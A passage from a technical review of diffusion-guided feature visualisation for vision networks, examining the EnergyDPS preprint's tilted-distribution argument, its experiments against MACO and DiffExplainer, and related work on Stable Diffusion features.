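where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and β is set so that the average activation is exactly m. The formula tilts the natural distribution towards images with high activation, and a larger β tilts it further.

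The proof is short. From the formula, log[q_β(x)/p(x)] = β · s(x) − log Z. For any other distribution q, it follows that

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β · (average activation under q) − log Z.

If q reaches m, the last two terms sum to at least βm − log Z, which is the divergence of q_β. The remaining term, KL(q‖q_β), is never negative and is zero only if q is q_β. So every other distribution that reaches m is further from natural images than q_β is.

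Imagine a world with only three images: a street, a bird and a close-up of a wing. Their natural probabilities are 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and a neuron's activations for them are 0, 2 and 5. With β = 1, the program multiplies the probabilities by 1, e² and e⁵ and rescales them. The table compares the result with three other ways of choosing images:

| | Street | Bird | Wing | Average activation | Divergence from natural images |
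|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 2.71 | 1.24 |
| Streets and wings only | 0.46 | 0 | 0.54 | 2.71 | 1.97 |
| Everything with activation above 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| Pure maximisation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4.61 |

Pure maximisation shows only the wing, but the tilted distribution shows that the neuron also responds to whole birds. By the proof, a distribution with the same average activation but no whole birds would be further from natural images.

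Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the tilted distribution is log p(x) + β · s(x), the sum that Montavon and colleagues examined, with β as the weight on the neuron. PPGN aimed to sample from the same kind of product. The preprint adds a reason for choosing this combination over others, but that reason depends on accepting the two requirements. Staying close to natural images is a sensible way to keep pictures readable, but the method will miss the pattern that activates a neuron most strongly if that pattern never occurs in nature. An image with p(x) = 0 has no chance of appearing, however strongly it activates the neuron.

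### The case against photographs, single maxima and prompts

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this framework to criticise the established methods. Collecting the photographs that activate a neuron most amounts to setting a cutoff and discarding everything below it. In the three-image world, a cutoff at 1 gives an average activation of 2.10 and a divergence of 1.20, while a tilted distribution with the same average has a divergence of only 0.69. Most images that pass the cutoff also tend to have activations just above it, as the birds do. A small change in the cutoff can also change the result abruptly. A cutoff of 1.9 gives 97% birds, and a cutoff of 2.1 gives none. By comparison, raising β from 1 to 1.1 only increases the share of wings from 34% to 42%.

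These points apply to sampling from everything above a cutoff. A researcher who looks only at the four strongest photographs does not see the borderline cases. The preprint also objects to that practice, because a few extreme pictures from a finite collection may not represent the neuron. This is fair, but fixing it does not require a generator. One could draw real photographs at random with weights proportional to exp(β · s(x)). The preprint describes this option and shows that it selects only the strongest photographs as β approaches infinity. At a moderate β, with enough photographs, it would approximate the same tilted distribution and could not add anything unnatural.

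The preprint argues against searching for a single best image because the most probable point of a distribution can be quite untypical of it. Suppose that every pixel of a 100-pixel image is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The most probable image is plain grey, with every pixel at zero. But a typical sample has a norm of about 10, and the chance of a norm below 5 is less than one in a million. Someone who saw only the grey image would therefore learn very little about what the distribution produces. A penalty that favours the wrong images makes the problem worse, because the search relies on the penalty as a description of natural images.

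Its argument against prompts uses the same equation as the proof. If no prompt produces the tilted distribution exactly, the best available prompt must give images further from natural ones by at least KL(q‖q_β). This holds for any restricted set of distributions, so it doesn't show that prompts lose more than other methods. Experiments are needed to measure the loss. In one run, on a feature whose images suggest wings, DEXTER's best picture reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. That fits the argument, but a single feature is weak evidence.

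A toy experiment in two dimensions, where the true distribution p is known, compared the methods at equal average activation. Guided diffusion stayed closest to p at all three activation levels tested. But the penalty used in the competing optimisation method only rewarded points for being higher on the vertical axis. Because this penalty was unrelated to p, the experiment was very unlikely to favour that method.

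### From the formula to a program

The preprint's method, EnergyDPS (energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling), follows the guided steps described above, with β as part of the guidance strength. Sampling exactly from the tilted distribution would require computing, for each noisy image, the average of exp(β · s(x₀)) over all the clean images that could have produced it. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of one estimated clean image.

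The exact calculation and the EnergyDPS estimate can differ. Suppose that a noisy image could equally well turn into a street with activation 0 or a wing with activation 4. With β = 1, the exact calculation gives log[(1 + e⁴)/2], or about 3.3. EnergyDPS measures the activation on a blurry average of street and wing, which might be only 1, and the gradients may differ as well. The EnergyDPS team accept this inaccuracy because their method works for any neuron straight away. A more exact alternative would require training an extra network for each of the thousands of targets they had in mind.

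Those targets are sparse autoencoder features, not neurons. The weighted sets discussed earlier left open how to choose the weights, and a sparse autoencoder is one way to learn them. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activity from that list. Because only a few of the numbers can be nonzero at once, each tends to respond to one kind of thing. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars may contribute to a separate feature for each.

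The team tested this by running EnergyDPS on 100 random neurons and 100 random features. The language model GPT-5.4 rated how clearly the four pictures for each shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Features averaged 2.90 and neurons 2.24, and 74% of the features scored 3 or 4, compared with 28% of the neurons. If that holds for human viewers too, some of the muddled images in earlier research came more from the choice of target than from any fault in the search.

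A feature has a separate activation at each position in the layer, so the team needed to combine these into one score:

s = 0.3 · (largest activation) + 0.7 · (average activation, counting negative values as zero).

They report that this makes the search more stable than using the largest activation alone and helps to suppress repeated textures. But it could also encourage repetition. In their layer of 256 positions, a feature with an activation of 20 at one position and 0 elsewhere scores about 6, while one with an activation of 20 everywhere scores 20. A picture full of hearts would score higher than a picture of one heart, unless it was too unnatural for the diffusion model to generate. The program also switches the guidance off whenever the score passes a preset cap, which prevents extreme activations but is another departure from the formula.

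### A comparison on 100 features

The target network was a convolutional member of DINOv3, a family of vision networks trained without labels. The preprint gives its design as "ResNeXt Large", which is probably a slip for ConvNeXt. The team trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on one of the network's middle layers, with 64 features active at each position, until it explained 85% of the variation in the layer's activity. They then chose 100 features at random from those with high activations.

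For each feature, they made images with EnergyDPS, MACO and DiffExplainer, and adjusted each method so that its images activated the feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activate it most. This is a good precaution, because a method can easily produce more natural-looking images by activating the feature less. Raters then saw four images at a time without knowing which method had made them. The raters described what the four had in common and scored how clear it was, from 1 (no visible concept) to 4 (very clear).

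| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation score | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP (image quality) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM (image quality) | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Clarity, human raters | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Disagreement between descriptions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The first row shows how closely the team matched the activations. Higher is better in the other rows except the last, which measures how far apart the raters' descriptions were in meaning. EnergyDPS did best on all six of these measures, though its lead over DiffExplainer on NRQM is negligible. The text of *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* instead describes its NRQM result as comparable to MACO and higher than DiffExplainer. That description fits the separate figures for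 the wing feature but not the averages over 100 features.

Only four people took part, and they disagreed widely:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 |

All four raters preferred EnergyDPS, but much of its lead over MACO comes from rater 3, who gave MACO almost the lowest possible score. Without that rater, the gap shrinks from 0.86 points to 0.30. The individual scores also don't average to the published totals. Their averages are 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer, which puts MACO above DiffExplainer, the reverse of their published order.

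The team ran the rival methods themselves, and there is reason to doubt that they used MACO as Fel and colleagues designed it. Their appendix expands the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describes a search over pixels that keeps the activation stable under simple transformations. Fel and colleagues' MACO stands for magnitude constrained optimisation, which fixes the strength of every wave and searches only over phases. The team's MACO images often had fine, noisy patterns, which fixed magnitudes should limit. If they tested a different method under the same name, the comparison is weak evidence about Fel and colleagues' method.

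The comparison with DiffExplainer is also harder to interpret because the two methods used different generators. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion, while EnergyDPS used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the sparse autoencoder's training images. The team consider this a handicap for EnergyDPS, since models that work without prompts often produce poorer images. It could equally be an advantage, because the generator tends to produce the subjects that the features respond to. BrainDiVE shows that guidance works with Stable Diffusion, so researchers could remove this difference by running both methods on it.

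The raters also did not see the photographs that activated each feature most strongly, which had outperformed synthetic images in Borowski's study. They judged whether four images clearly shared a concept, but did not predict how a feature would respond to a new picture. A rater can be confident that the images share a concept and still be wrong about what the feature responds to.

### How much does the diffusion model add?

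In one test, the EnergyDPS team replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and the NRQM score barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow generator can distort the results and make them worse, and that users should interpret the images relative to the generator that made them.

The quality measures also have a weakness, because an image can evidently score well on them even when its generator is a poor match for the feature. The face-only generator still beat both MACO and DiffExplainer on QualiCLIP, and was level with DiffExplainer on NRQM, although the 100 features were chosen at random and presumably included many unrelated to faces. So the quality scores in the main comparison are no evidence that EnergyDPS showed what the features respond to.

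The team ran another experiment to warn against adding a second goal to the search, as DiffExplainer and DEXTER do when they also raise a category's probability. They guided the diffusion model by both a feature and CLIP's measure of how well the picture matched a description of a great white shark. Across four of the resulting images, the match with the description rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the subject changed greatly, while the feature's score stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They got a similar result when they guided the image towards a reference picture.

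The experiment supports their warning. It also shows that very different pictures can activate a feature about equally, so something other than the feature must determine which one is generated. Here it was the shark description, but without a description the diffusion model will produce whatever is most common in its training images. A high activation therefore doesn't establish that the feature accounts for the main subject of the picture.

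Guidance can produce images at several levels of activation. For one feature, weakly activating images showed green surfaces and white lines like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. Strongly activating images consistently showed a tennis ball, with more varied surroundings. A search for the maximum would have shown the ball and might have missed the court. The courts may have come from the diffusion model's training rather than from the feature's response to them, but the images without a clear ball still activated the feature somewhat, so something in them must have contributed to the activation. Removing the lines or changing the colour of the surface would show what it was.

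For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, the team also measured how far guidance moved whole sets of images, generating 2,000 images at each strength. The average activation was about 0.001 without guidance. As they raised it to 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2, a statistical distance from the unguided images rose from 0.3 to 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7. The tilted distribution is the closest to natural images among those that reach a given activation, but it can still be far from them when the feature is rare.

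### Costs and acknowledged limits

On one H100 graphics processor, EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image and 14.6 gigabytes of memory, MACO took 48 seconds and 7.8 gigabytes, and DiffExplainer took 217 seconds and 26.5 gigabytes. Finding the ImageNet photographs that activate a feature most strongly took 4,252 seconds, or about 71 minutes. But a single pass through the collection can record every feature at once, so 100 features would take about 43 seconds each, less than any of the synthetic methods.

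*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges, as the method's main limitation, that a generator of natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. The preprint also distinguishes realism from interpretability, and justifies using natural images because people can inspect them and the network was trained on them. For raw data that mean nothing to a viewer, such as seismic recordings, it suggests applying the same principle to a more readable form of the data, for example a reconstructed map of how fast waves travel underground.

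### Features inside the diffusion model

Researchers can also visualise the neurons and features inside a diffusion model itself. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied activation maximisation to sparse autoencoder features in one layer of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on images in many artistic styles. They searched over the latent with hand-designed priors for 100 steps, which took about a minute per feature. Because a feature can be active at different stages of denoising, they made separate images for up to three stages at which it was often active.

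The search collapsed into noise unless it began from a suitable picture, which they made by artificially strengthening the feature while the diffusion model generated an image. As with the averaged photographs of 2016, a pattern in the final picture might come from the starting picture rather than the feature. In the best example, the search produced strokes running diagonally from the top left to the bottom right. This pattern did not come from the starting pictures, which had no consistent diagonal. The dataset images that activated this feature had no common subject but shared the same diagonal composition, which is hard to notice without the synthetic image.

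Other features produced human figures, roses and cables, while single channels of the same layer tended to produce mixtures, such as eyes, paws and feathers together. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all the images by eye and studied only one layer. The diagonal images also pushed the feature to activations of 7 to 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use, so they show what the feature responds to outside the model's ordinary conditions.
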